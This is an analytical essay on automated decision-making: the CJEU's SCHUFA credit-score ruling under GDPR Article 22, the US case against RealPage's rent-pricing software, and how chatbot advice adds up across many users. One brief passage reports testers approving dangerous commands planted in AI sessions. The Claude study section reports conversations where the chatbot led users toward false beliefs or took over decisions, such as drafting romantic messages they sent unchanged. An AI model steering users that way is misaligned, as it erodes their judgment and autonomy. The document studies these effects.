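
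SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It calculates how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan, by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. SCHUFA doesn't lend money itself, so its scoring system is a predictor and the lenders who buy the scores are the operators.

A consumer known in the case as OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase data she said was wrong. According to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), SCHUFA replied that her score was 85.96 per cent. It outlined its method but wouldn't say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that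 its customers made the decisions.

If that score was her chance of repaying, whether a bank should refuse her depends on how much it would gain or lose on the loan. Suppose a bank earns €500 when a borrower repays and loses €5,000 when one doesn't. It breaks even at a repayment chance of about 91 per cent, so it would turn OQ down. A bank that earned €1,000 and lost the same amount would break even at about 83 per cent and could accept her. The best argument for SCHUFA's position is that someone at each bank has to decide what score is high enough.

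In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and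 contest the decision. People are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

SCHUFA owed OQ none of this under Article 22 if the bank alone had made a decision. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, writes that companies had generally assumed the article didn't apply to them as long as a human took the last step. She also writes that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse OQ. But the judgment doesn't mention such an employee or describe how the lender reached its decision.

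### How the Court reasoned

The judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), takes the conditions of Article 22 in turn:

1. There has to be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble says that a decision may include "a measure", and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court concluded that the term is broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
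2. The decision has to rest solely on automated processing. All sides accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which the GDPR defines as a form of automated processing.
3. The decision has to affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

The Court therefore held that producing a score is itself a decision when the score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit. It considered whether SCHUFA's scoring was automated and what effect the score had at the bank. On this reasoning, producing the score still counts as a decision when a clerk signs the refusal letter, if the clerk almost never goes against the score.

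The Court supported this reading by considering what would happen if the score were only a preparatory step. OQ couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. Even if the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision, the bank generally couldn't explain the score, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. Two companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work.

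Under the ruling, scoring of this kind is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law authorised the scoring. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulates the use of scores but not their creation. The Court of Justice didn't rule that SCHUFA had broken the law or that OQ should have received her loan.

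The argument about explanations is persuasive, but it may not require calling the score a decision. The GDPR grants the right to meaningful information about automated decisions "at least in those cases", which leaves room for a duty to explain other profiling too. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) reports that national courts disagree about whether the right extends beyond Article 22. If it does, SCHUFA could have owed OQ an explanation even if the bank had made the only decision. She would still have lacked Article 22's protections against SCHUFA, including its prohibition on solely automated decisions.

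### How strongly is "strongly"?

Under the ruling, a score is an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The phrase comes from the Wiesbaden court's question. The Court of Justice did not set a percentage for "strongly" or a method of proving it, and it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding about how banks behave.

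A refusal rate alone can mislead. Suppose two banks each receive 200 applications from people with low scores. At each bank, 190 of the applicants also have missed payments or too little income on the bank's own records, and the bank refuses them all. The other ten have good incomes and have always paid on time.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of all low-scoring applicants | 199 of 200 (99.5%) | 192 of 200 (96%) |
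| Refused, of those whose other records were good | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Both banks refuse almost all applicants with low scores, but only Bank A usually follows the score when its own records support a different decision. The useful evidence is in the few cases where the score and the records conflict, and a refused applicant can't search the bank's files for them.

The Wiesbaden finding also concerns only low scores. A bank could reject half of its high-scoring applicants for its own reasons and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score. Its staff would then be using their judgement only to turn more people away.

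At both banks, people set the goal of lending to customers who will repay, choose the cut-off, send the refusals and could stop buying scores. At Bank A, it is doubtful whether anyone makes or checks the decision on an individual application. The loop also gives poor feedback on refusals, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. If the forecast was too pessimistic, neither the bank nor SCHUFA will find out unless another lender accepts her.

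### Who answers for the use of a score

Genicot welcomes the ruling but points out that a score's legal status now seems to depend on what the buyer does with it. SCHUFA could sell the same score to two banks and be making a decision in one case but not the other. SCHUFA also has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, so it would need to know in advance how each customer will use the score. Employers and insurance companies often use credit scores too, and may give them different weight.

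One solution he suggests is to treat every credit agency's score as a decision. He cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, whatever anyone later uses them for, and to describe the main factors that lowered them. A uniform rule would be easier to apply, but Article 22 does more than require disclosure, so even a score that Bank B hardly uses would be unlawful unless it fell within an exception.

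The ruling also requires less of SCHUFA than the criticism suggests. SCHUFA only has to foresee whether its scores will largely determine the outcome, not everything a customer might do, and it can find this out much more easily than a loan applicant can. As a condition of sale, it could require customers to report their cut-offs and how often they depart from them. But Genicot expects the ruling to affect any score or profile that one organisation produces and another uses, and a small firm selling forecasts to large banks might struggle to impose such terms.

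A later judgment weakens SCHUFA's other defence, trade secrecy. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). According to Mike, it held that people must receive an intelligible explanation of how an automated system used their data, even when the company claims a trade secret. A court or supervisory authority has to weigh the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

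Mike also describes a fine that the Swedish data protection authority imposed on Klarna Bank in 2022. Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data it used, but the authority also required the bank to disclose the circumstances that always lead to a refusal. In a case like OQ's, perhaps no single company knows those circumstances, because SCHUFA knows why her score was 85.96 per cent and the lender knows what score she needed.

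### When a human reviewer counts

A bank or agency might try to escape Article 22 by having a person review each result, so that the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing. Mike concludes from decisions by European courts and data protection authorities that a nominal review isn't enough. A reviewer who has no criteria for interpreting the output, or no authority to depart from it, only rubber-stamps it. For example, a clerk who sees a score and a red light without knowing what produced either would lack the criteria, and one who needs a director's signature to approve a low-scoring applicant might lack the authority.

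Meeting both conditions doesn't ensure that anyone checks. Anthropic's testers were free to refuse the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, but most testers approved them. Loan officers are trained for their work and may do better, but they have less to alert them, because a mistaken loan refusal looks like any other.

A bank could run a similar test by taking 100 old applications from people who repaid their loans, replacing their scores with low ones, and mixing the altered files in with a reviewer's normal work. If the reviewer refused 90 of them, the score would be determining most of the outcomes, whatever the reviewer's formal authority. Because only the score has changed, this would measure its influence more directly than a refusal rate does. Courts could also use the result to decide whether a bank "draws strongly" on a score.

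A reviewer who often overrides the score may still make the results worse. Suppose a bank's system refuses 200 people, 20 of whom would have repaid. A reviewer who reverses 30 of the refusals at random will, on average, lend to three people who repay and 27 who default. The conditions Mike describes require that a reviewer be able to depart from the score, but not that doing so improve the results. A reviewer is most likely to help when they have information the system lacks. An applicant can supply some of it, for instance by showing that an entry in her file is wrong, as OQ said some of hers were. This is one reason the right to give one's own view matters, as well as the right to human intervention.

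### The attempt to amend Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that Michael and Kostekoglou (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus*, describe as an effort to simplify EU digital law. The Commission wanted to recast the right as a list of conditions under which organisations may make fully automated decisions, and to make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objected in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could then become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it.

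The change has to pass both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. In March 2026 EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the changes to Article 22 "appear to have been removed" from the Council's first compromise text.

They soon returned in a narrower form. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April, explains that the second compromise kept the existing prohibition and its limited exceptions but also included the Commission's point about contracts. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, took the same approach. Its preamble says an organisation may automate a decision even though a human could also make it.

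It is less clear what happened to this wording afterwards. In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) listed the main simplifications to the GDPR in a fourth draft. The list didn't name Article 22, but it might have left out a change this small. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). A summary of that position, the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, doesn't mention Article 22 either. It notes that negotiations can start only once Parliament has adopted its own position. Until Parliament and the Council agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

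Even if the May wording became law, it would probably help a bank that scores its own applicants more than it would help SCHUFA, which has no contract with the people it scores. The wording doesn't define "decision" or specify how strongly a bank may draw on a score, so the test from OQ's case would remain. A bank relying on the contract exception would still have to let a refused applicant ask for human intervention, but the intervention could come after the software had refused the loan.

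## RealPage, many landlords following one pricing system

When many landlords follow one system's rent recommendations, each landlord's decision also changes the market for the others, whereas a bank that follows a credit score decides one applicant's loan at a time. A tenant whose building raises the rent gains little by moving next door if that building has raised its rent too.

RealPage, a company in Richardson, Texas, is the largest provider of rent-setting software for US apartment buildings. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued it, claiming that its software had weakened competition between landlords.

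### From lease records to a recommended rent

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains a proposed settlement of the case, describes three RealPage products. YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), use confidential records from landlords' property management software, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The third, Lease Rent Options (LRO), uses data that each landlord enters by hand.

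AIRM contains three predictors. One estimates how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment at a given property, and the other two estimate how likely current tenants are to renew. The software combines these forecasts with other inputs and recommends a rent for each floor plan, or type of apartment. Rules called guardrails can then override the recommended rent.

To decide how far to move a rent, the software also needs the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which demand falls when the rent rises by 1 per cent. RealPage has said it estimates this partly from pooled, anonymised rent data. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) reproduces a RealPage presentation in which the property manager's screen has two buttons, "Accept Rates" and "Review Rates".

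RealPage says that managers may follow, modify or ignore its recommendations. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a press report that managers accept them 80 to 90 per cent of the time. That figure measures influence imperfectly, because some managers might have charged the recommended rent anyway. If the system recommends adding $50 and a manager adds $40, the manager has rejected the recommendation but made 80 per cent of the change. This share is called the pass-through.

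With YieldStar or AIRM, the loop runs as follows:

1. RealPage's software collects records from landlords A, B, C and many others.
2. It recommends rents to each of them.
3. Each landlord's staff accept or change the rents, or an auto-accept feature applies them.
4. Renters sign, renew or go elsewhere, depending partly on what the other landlords charge.
5. The landlords' systems record the results, which feed into later recommendations.

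A never has to agree anything with B, or even know that B is a customer. Each has a contract with RealPage and can follow RealPage's advice purely to increase its own income. Landlords who do this form a collective actuator, which is a large number of people who produce a joint effect by carrying out one system's advice without coordinating.

### What the Justice Department alleged

Eight states joined the original lawsuit, and in January 2025 the plaintiffs added six property management companies as defendants. They alleged that RealPage and the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share confidential data and to use software that aligned their rents, and that RealPage had monopolised the market for such software. The claim about aligned rents rested on each landlord's separate agreement with RealPage. But the department also alleged that competing landlords had discussed pricing strategies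 directly with each other at RealPage's user meetings.

Some of the alleged alignment came from the guardrails. The software used competitors' data to set a floor and a ceiling for each rent, but it enforced only the floor. With a floor of $1,600 and a ceiling of $1,900, it would recommend $1,600 if the model calculated $1,550, but it could recommend $1,950 if the model calculated that amount.

The Justice Department's summary of the complaint lists auto-accept and RealPage's pricing advisers among the ways the company encouraged landlords to follow its recommendations. According to the complaint, RealPage pushed customers to turn on auto-accept, and managers who wanted to reject an AIRM recommendation had to give a business reason separately for each floor plan. With auto-accept on, the software is no longer an oracle, because it changes rents without anyone reading its recommendations.

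The department also quoted a RealPage executive who told a landlord that competitors' data could show when there was room for "a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase" that day. Fortune (2024) quotes another executive from the complaint, who saw a "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in competing in a way that held the industry back.

RealPage called the claims "devoid of merit". ProPublica reports that the company's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, later said RealPage believed its use of data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies". In one of the prosecutors' examples, also reported by ProPublica, a landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25 per cent within 11 months. One landlord's increases are weak evidence of the software's effect, since its rents might have risen anyway.

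Renters had already brought their own lawsuits. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the court in that litigation declined to treat the arrangement as straightforward price-fixing, which is illegal whatever its effects. The court instead applied the "rule of reason", which requires examining the effects on competition, partly because the landlords had not communicated directly, had started using the software at different times, and had not fully delegated pricing to it. Human involvement in pricing therefore helped the defendants, but how much weight it deserves depends on how easily a manager could reject the software's recommendations. This is why the allegations about auto-accept and written reasons matter.

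### The settlement proposed in November 2025

On 24 November 2025 the department filed a proposed judgment that RealPage had accepted. It would change most parts of the loop.

| Part of the loop | Alleged practice | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | The software used competitors' confidential data | It may use only the landlord's own confidential data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
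| Training the models | RealPage used competitors' confidential data | The data must be at least 12 months old and not come from active leases |
| Guardrails | Rents could pass the ceiling but not the floor | Rents may pass either limit by the same percentage, which the landlord chooses |
| Accepting | RealPage promoted auto-accept and made rejection laborious | Each landlord sets its own auto-accept rules, and RealPage may not reward acceptance or impede rejection |
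| User meetings | Competitors discussed pricing strategies | RealPage may not discuss pricing strategies or help landlords do so |

The judgment would last seven years, though the department could end it after four. A monitor would oversee RealPage for at least three years, and the department could inspect the software's code. The settlement includes no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing, according to *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. RealPage said it would continue to help landlords make "informed, independent decisions".

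The settlement can't take effect as a judgment until a federal court in North Carolina finds it in the public interest, but RealPage agreed to follow the terms in the meantime. MassLandlords, a landlords' association, describes the settlement as still awaiting approval in an undated article, *RealPage, Greystar, Other Landlords Agree to Settlement in DOJ Antitrust Lawsuit*. Greystar, the country's largest property manager, had reached its own settlement in August 2025.

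### Better pricing or joint pricing

Calder-Wang and Kim distinguish two ways the software could change rents. It could help each landlord respond faster to the market, or it could recommend the rents that maximise the combined profit of all its users. Either could raise rents, so higher rents at buildings that use the software wouldn't prove that it weakened competition.

Their main data cover rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019, with 37,216 buildings and 7.2 million apartments by the end. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used YieldStar or LRO, and when each company started. By 2019 about a quarter of the buildings used one of the two.

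Recessions help separate the explanations. In a recession, a landlord who responds faster will cut rents sooner and fill more apartments, whereas joint pricing keeps rents up and more apartments empty. From 2008 to 2010, landlords using the software charged lower rents and had higher occupancy than comparable non-users, which is good evidence of faster response. From 2014 to 2016 they charged higher rents and had lower occupancy, but both explanations predict that in a recovery.

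Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods. If the software only improves each landlord's response, rents and occupancy at buildings that use it should move in the same direction as more of their neighbours adopt it. If landlords price jointly, rents should rise and occupancy should fall. They found higher rents and lower occupancy where more buildings used the same software, and no significant effect from neighbours who used the other product. However, rising costs shared by the buildings in a neighbourhood could also raise rents and lower occupancy.

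Their third step was a statistical model of how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. For any observed rent, the model gives one mark-up if landlords compete and a larger one if they price jointly. Subtracting each mark-up from the rent gives two estimates of the landlord's costs. The researchers then checked which estimates behaved more like real costs. For example, a new rival nearby should affect the rent a landlord can charge but not the cost of running the landlord's building.

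Joint pricing fitted better among users of YieldStar and, separately, among users of LRO before RealPage bought that product in December 2017. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant evidence of joint pricing across the two groups. They estimate that joint pricing added an average of $25 a month to the mark-up on each apartment in 2019. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for the 4.2 million apartments they count comes to $1.26 billion.

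The test separates coordination from faster response much better than a comparison of rents could, but it only shows which of two models fits better. Calder-Wang and Kim state that they did not detect an act of coordination and could not examine the algorithms. RealPage's purchase of LRO had no significant effect on rents or occupancy. Users may never have priced jointly, or RealPage may have kept the two systems separate, as other evidence suggests. The data also end before RealPage introduced AIRM in 2020.

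Pooled information can also change rents even when every landlord still maximises its own profit, as Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues point out in a preliminary paper, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026). They are developing a method to measure this effect separately from collusion.

### How the White House reached $70 a month

In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the US president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that coordination cost renters in buildings using RealPage's software an average of $70 a month in 2023, or 4 per cent of their rent. It put the total at $3.8 billion. To make these estimates, the council combined RealPage's usage figures with average rents for each metropolitan area.

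The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) sets out the calculation. It takes two elasticities from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's work. If a typical building raises its rent by 1 per cent on its own, demand for its apartments falls by 4.79 per cent. If every building does so, demand falls by only 1.93 per cent, because renters have fewer cheaper places to go. For a group of buildings with a share s of the market, the council draws a straight line between the two:

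elasticity = 4.79 − 2.86s

The most profitable mark-up, as a fraction of the rent, is 1 divided by the elasticity. The council uses this rule to infer costs from the observed rent, then works out what competing landlords with the same costs would charge. For a metropolitan area with a single pricing system and a rent of $1,750, the formula gives:

| Share of apartments using the system | Elasticity for the group | Rent if landlords competed | Cost of coordination |
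|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.50 | $1,721 | $29 |
| 20% | 4.22 | $1,687 | $63 |
| 40% | 3.65 | $1,605 | $145 |

The calculation leaves out any benefit from faster response, because it assumes perfect pricing in both cases and varies only whose profit landlords maximise. But it also assumes that landlords coordinate. The formula would give a cost of $63 at a 20 per cent share even if every manager ignored the software. The council relies on Calder-Wang and Kim for evidence that joint pricing happens. It acknowledges that the software isn't responsible for the cost if landlords would have coordinated anyway.

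RealPage complained that the council had never contacted it, Axios reported in *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024). The council considers its total a lower bound because higher rents at buildings that use the software let other landlords charge more too.

The higher rents of 2023 may explain part of the gap between $70 and $25, but they can't explain all of it. I give more weight to the $25 because it comes from a model of how renters choose between particular buildings, while the council applied a single linear formula to averages for whole metropolitan areas.

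### Share, acceptance and data

In the table, doubling the market share from 20 to 40 per cent more than doubles the cost, because renters have fewer alternatives.

Acceptance matters because a recommendation changes a rent only if somebody applies it. Under joint pricing, a landlord could earn more by charging slightly less than the software recommends. With the 20 per cent share in the table, and if demand stays equally sensitive to price, a landlord who alone cut the rent from $1,750 to $1,687 would earn about 1 per cent more profit. But the landlord would need room for 19 per cent more tenants, which a nearly full building doesn't have. The gain is so small that having to write a reason for each floor plan might be enough to discourage undercutting.

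The evidence on shared data is less clear. YieldStar pooled landlords' records automatically, while LRO relied on what each landlord entered, which sometimes included competitors' confidential information. Calder-Wang and Kim's test nevertheless favoured joint pricing among users of each product. The test may be detecting something else that users of the same product have in common, or landlords may need less pooled data to price jointly than the lawsuit suggests, in which case restricting data will solve only part of the problem.

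### Who was after the higher rents?

Each landlord set the goal of earning more from its own buildings and could reject a recommended rent or cancel its contract. No landlord could have raised rents across a city alone, but a landlord could know about the joint effect and count on it. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew the software would align rents, and that they talked about a rising tide raising all ships.

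RealPage's designers had more control over the joint outcome than any landlord did. They let rents rise above the ceiling but not fall below the floor, a rule that would push rents up whatever the models predicted. Together with the executives' remarks, this makes the designers the most likely to have sought higher rents across the market, though no court has tested that evidence at trial.

Calder-Wang and Kim say it's unclear whether RealPage's software calculated rents from the elasticity of demand facing each building or from that facing all its users together. Using the first would favor each landlord's own profit, and using the second their joint profit, as if they were one large landlord.

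A system designed only to increase each building's own profit could still recommend the rents that landlords would set jointly. Suppose a fifth of the apartments in a city use the software and their rents usually rise together. When one building's rent rises by 1 per cent, its demand falls by only about 4.22 per cent, because some of its rivals' rents have risen too. If its rent rose alone, demand would fall by 4.79 per cent. Software that didn't account for the rivals' increases would use 4.22 instead of 4.79 as the building's own elasticity, and would therefore recommend the rent that is most profitable for the whole group.

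Calder-Wang and Kim's test can't distinguish this mistake from a deliberate design, because both produce the same rents. The settlement might not prevent the mistake either, because a building's own past records include periods when its rivals' rents were also rising.

An inspector with access to the code could check whether the software was deliberately designed for joint pricing by running it twice for the same building. The second run would mark the neighbouring buildings as non-customers and leave all the market data unchanged. If the recommended rent fell, the software would be using the number of neighbours who followed its advice, which is close to the kind of adaptation that Kenton and colleagues treat as evidence of an agent. If the rent stayed the same, any joint pricing would have to come from the data, the guardrails or the people who used them.

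## Chatbot advice followed by millions of separate users

The landlords who used RealPage's software had all bought a tool for setting rents, and many competed in the same cities. People who ask a chatbot about their savings, their job or their marriage may have nothing in common except the chatbot. They become its collective actuator only if it gives different people similar answers, they follow a substantial part of its advice, and the effects of their actions add up.

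### Similar answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measures how much language models repeat themselves and one another. The researchers collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from 25 models. The requests were of the kind people send to chatbots, such as asking for a slogan. To score the similarity of any two answers, the researchers used a program that turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Nearly identical texts score close to 1, and answers paired at random scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

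In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same request usually are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs also scored above 0.8, and their median was about 0.7, close to the lowest average between models. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But neither paper collected answers from people, so neither can show that a million users of one chatbot get more similar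 answers than a million people who ask a friend.

The two groups also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main clusters of answers, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled a set of the original project's answers, 90.2 per cent mentioned a river and only 3.3 per cent mentioned weaving. They also found that time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. When users act as a collective actuator, one dominant answer matters more than the number of clusters, because if nine users in ten receive the same recommendation, the rest can't offset much of its effect.

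While preparing an experiment on pensions for *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models the same table of eleven investment products and asked each model for a portfolio 100 times. GPT-4 Turbo returned its most common portfolio 32 times, and GPT-4o returned its most common one 16 times. These counts understate the agreement, because portfolios that differed by a single percentage point would count as different. GPT-4 Turbo's most common portfolio had 60 per cent in high-risk products, compared with 20 per cent for GPT-4o's. Users of one model might therefore make similar investments, while users of another partly offset them.

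Real users also describe their own circumstances, and some chatbots remember them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary model with two personalised ones, which drew on either earlier conversations or a survey, in a five-day trial with 992 people. The trial studied how personalisation affected users, not how much the advice varied between them. But varied advice can have a joint effect if it changes everyone's behaviour in the same direction. RealPage's software recommended a different rent for each floor plan, and a chatbot could advise one saver to hold 30 per cent in equities and another to hold 70 per cent, when both currently hold less than that.

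### When two firms share a good ranking

Giving many people similar advice can do harm even if the advice is better than what each would have decided alone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple model of hiring. Two firms each hire one candidate from the same pool, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

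Suppose there are three candidates and only one is any good. A firm's own ranking puts the good candidate first half of the time and is otherwise in random order. The algorithm's ranking puts the good candidate first 70 per cent of the time and is otherwise random. A firm's chance of hiring the good candidate then depends on both firms' choices:

| This firm uses | If the other firm uses the algorithm | If the other firm ranks for itself |
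|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 45.0% | 54.2% |
| Its own ranking | 40.8% | 45.8% |

Each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each has a 45.0 per cent chance of hiring the good candidate, compared with 45.8 per cent if both rank candidates themselves. The firm that hires second loses the most from sharing the algorithm. If the first firm follows the algorithm and hires the wrong person, the second uses the same mistaken ranking, whereas an independent ranking would give it another chance to spot the good candidate.

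The loss in this example is less than one percentage point, and two recent papers suggest that such losses need not be large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a hiring market with advice and concludes that the risk to overall welfare doesn't seem serious in markets that fit its model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared system could combine several independent estimates into one ranking. In its simulations, such a system did best, separate systems were a close second, and an ordinary shared system did somewhat worse.

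All of this concerns the quality of the decisions. Better advice wouldn't stop a joint effect, because a million savers who really do hold too little in equities would all buy at the same time.

### How much of the advice people carry out

Choi and colleagues ran their pension experiment in spring 2024 with 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55, all with workplace pensions that let them choose the investments. Each participant divided a hypothetical balance among the eleven products. Each then saw the portfolio favoured by one of the two models, described only as an AI system's recommendation, and could revise the original choice. Half of the participants also saw a short explanation of the recommendation. Participants could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won, depending on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

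Seventy-seven participants, or nearly a fifth, changed nothing. Of the 323 who made changes, 95 per cent moved towards the recommendation, but on average they made only about half of the suggested change. With the 77 counted as zero, the average for the whole group was 41 per cent.

Some people might have changed their portfolios on a second look even without advice, so the researchers compared the people who saw the aggressive portfolio with those who saw the conservative one. About 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the final portfolios, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 43 per cent. The explanations had no detectable effect.

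The choice of model mainly affected how much risk people took. Those who saw the aggressive portfolio ended up with 13.7 percentage points more in high-risk products than those who saw the conservative one. Their expected annual return was 1.2 percentage points higher and the standard deviation of their returns 2.1 points higher. But the two groups did not detectably differ in their Sharpe ratios, which measure the return above that of a safe investment for each unit of risk.

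Confidence may explain some of the resistance. After the task, 27 per cent of participants said that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but only 3 per cent held such a portfolio. Those who wrongly said this moved about 14 per cent of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26 per cent for everyone else. The question came after the decision, so some of them may have been justifying their choice.

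People report following personal advice more often. In a UK trial with 2,302 participants, 75 per cent of those who had discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later said they had followed its advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). This figure doesn't show how much of the advice each person carried out, so it can't replace the 37 per cent.

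People may follow more of a chatbot's advice when it is tailored to them. *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (2025) tested a chatbot that gave personalised sleep advice. Users followed a median of 48 per cent of its recommendations, compared with 37 per cent for a simpler chatbot whose advice they found less relevant. If this holds more widely, personalisation could make advice less alike across users while making them follow more of it, so it could either strengthen or weaken the combined effect of their actions.

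Repetition may reduce pass-through, at least for some users. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of the advice as the series went on, even though all of it was appropriate. The decline was smaller when the adviser gave no advice on some decisions. The Korean participants saw one recommendation once, so their 37 per cent may not last over many rounds of a closed loop.

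### What people tell Claude afterwards

In these experiments, researchers chose the topic or the advice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead studied about 1.5 million conversations that people had started themselves with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models rate whether each conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or take over decisions and actions that ought to express their own values.

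Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, involving false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software.

Some users had entered a closed loop much like Jackson Fall's. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, they asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, and Claude gave them the exact wording and sometimes told them how many hours to wait before sending it. They appeared to send the messages with little or no change, then came back for the next one.

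Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message that Claude had drafted. They found such signs in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. They consider this a lower bound because they couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next. Someone who sent a message, regretted it and never mentioned it to Claude would not be counted.

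The 0.018 per cent figure also measures something much narrower than pass-through. It excludes users who followed good advice and were happy with the result, as well as users who followed bad advice without realising it was bad. So it doesn't contradict the Korean result, and it can't show how often people do what Claude recommends.

### Adding up €300 a million times

A chatbot can affect many users without producing a joint effect. If it convinces one person that a neighbour is spying on him and another that she is a prophet, both may suffer, but their actions don't combine. Savers who trade in the same market do have a joint effect, because each purchase adds to total demand.

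Suppose a million users have €10,000 each, and a chatbot tells all of them to raise their share of equities by 10 percentage points. A user who followed the advice fully would move €1,000. If each user moves 30 per cent of that amount, or €300, a total of €300 million flows into equities.

Now suppose the chatbot is equally likely to advise each user to raise or lower the share, independently of its advice to other users. Everyone still moves €300, but most of the purchases and sales cancel out. The typical net amount grows with the square root of the number of users, so it is €300 × √1,000,000 = €300,000.

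| Advice | Typical net movement |
|---|---|
| Everyone hears "raise it" | €300 million |
| 51% hear "raise it" and 49% hear "lower it" | €6 million |
| Each user's direction is random | €300,000 |

In the middle row, a lean in the advice too slight for any user to notice produces a movement 20 times the typical random one, so even a little similarity in the advice is enough for a joint effect. The pass-through matters less, since halving it would only halve each figure in the table.

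Whether €300 million would move prices depends on the market and the timing. Spread over a year of about 250 trading days, it comes to €1.2 million a day, which would hardly affect the shares of the largest companies. If the same money went into one small company in a week, the price could jump. Early buyers might then conclude that the chatbot was right, much as depositors' withdrawals can make a forecast of a bank's failure come true.

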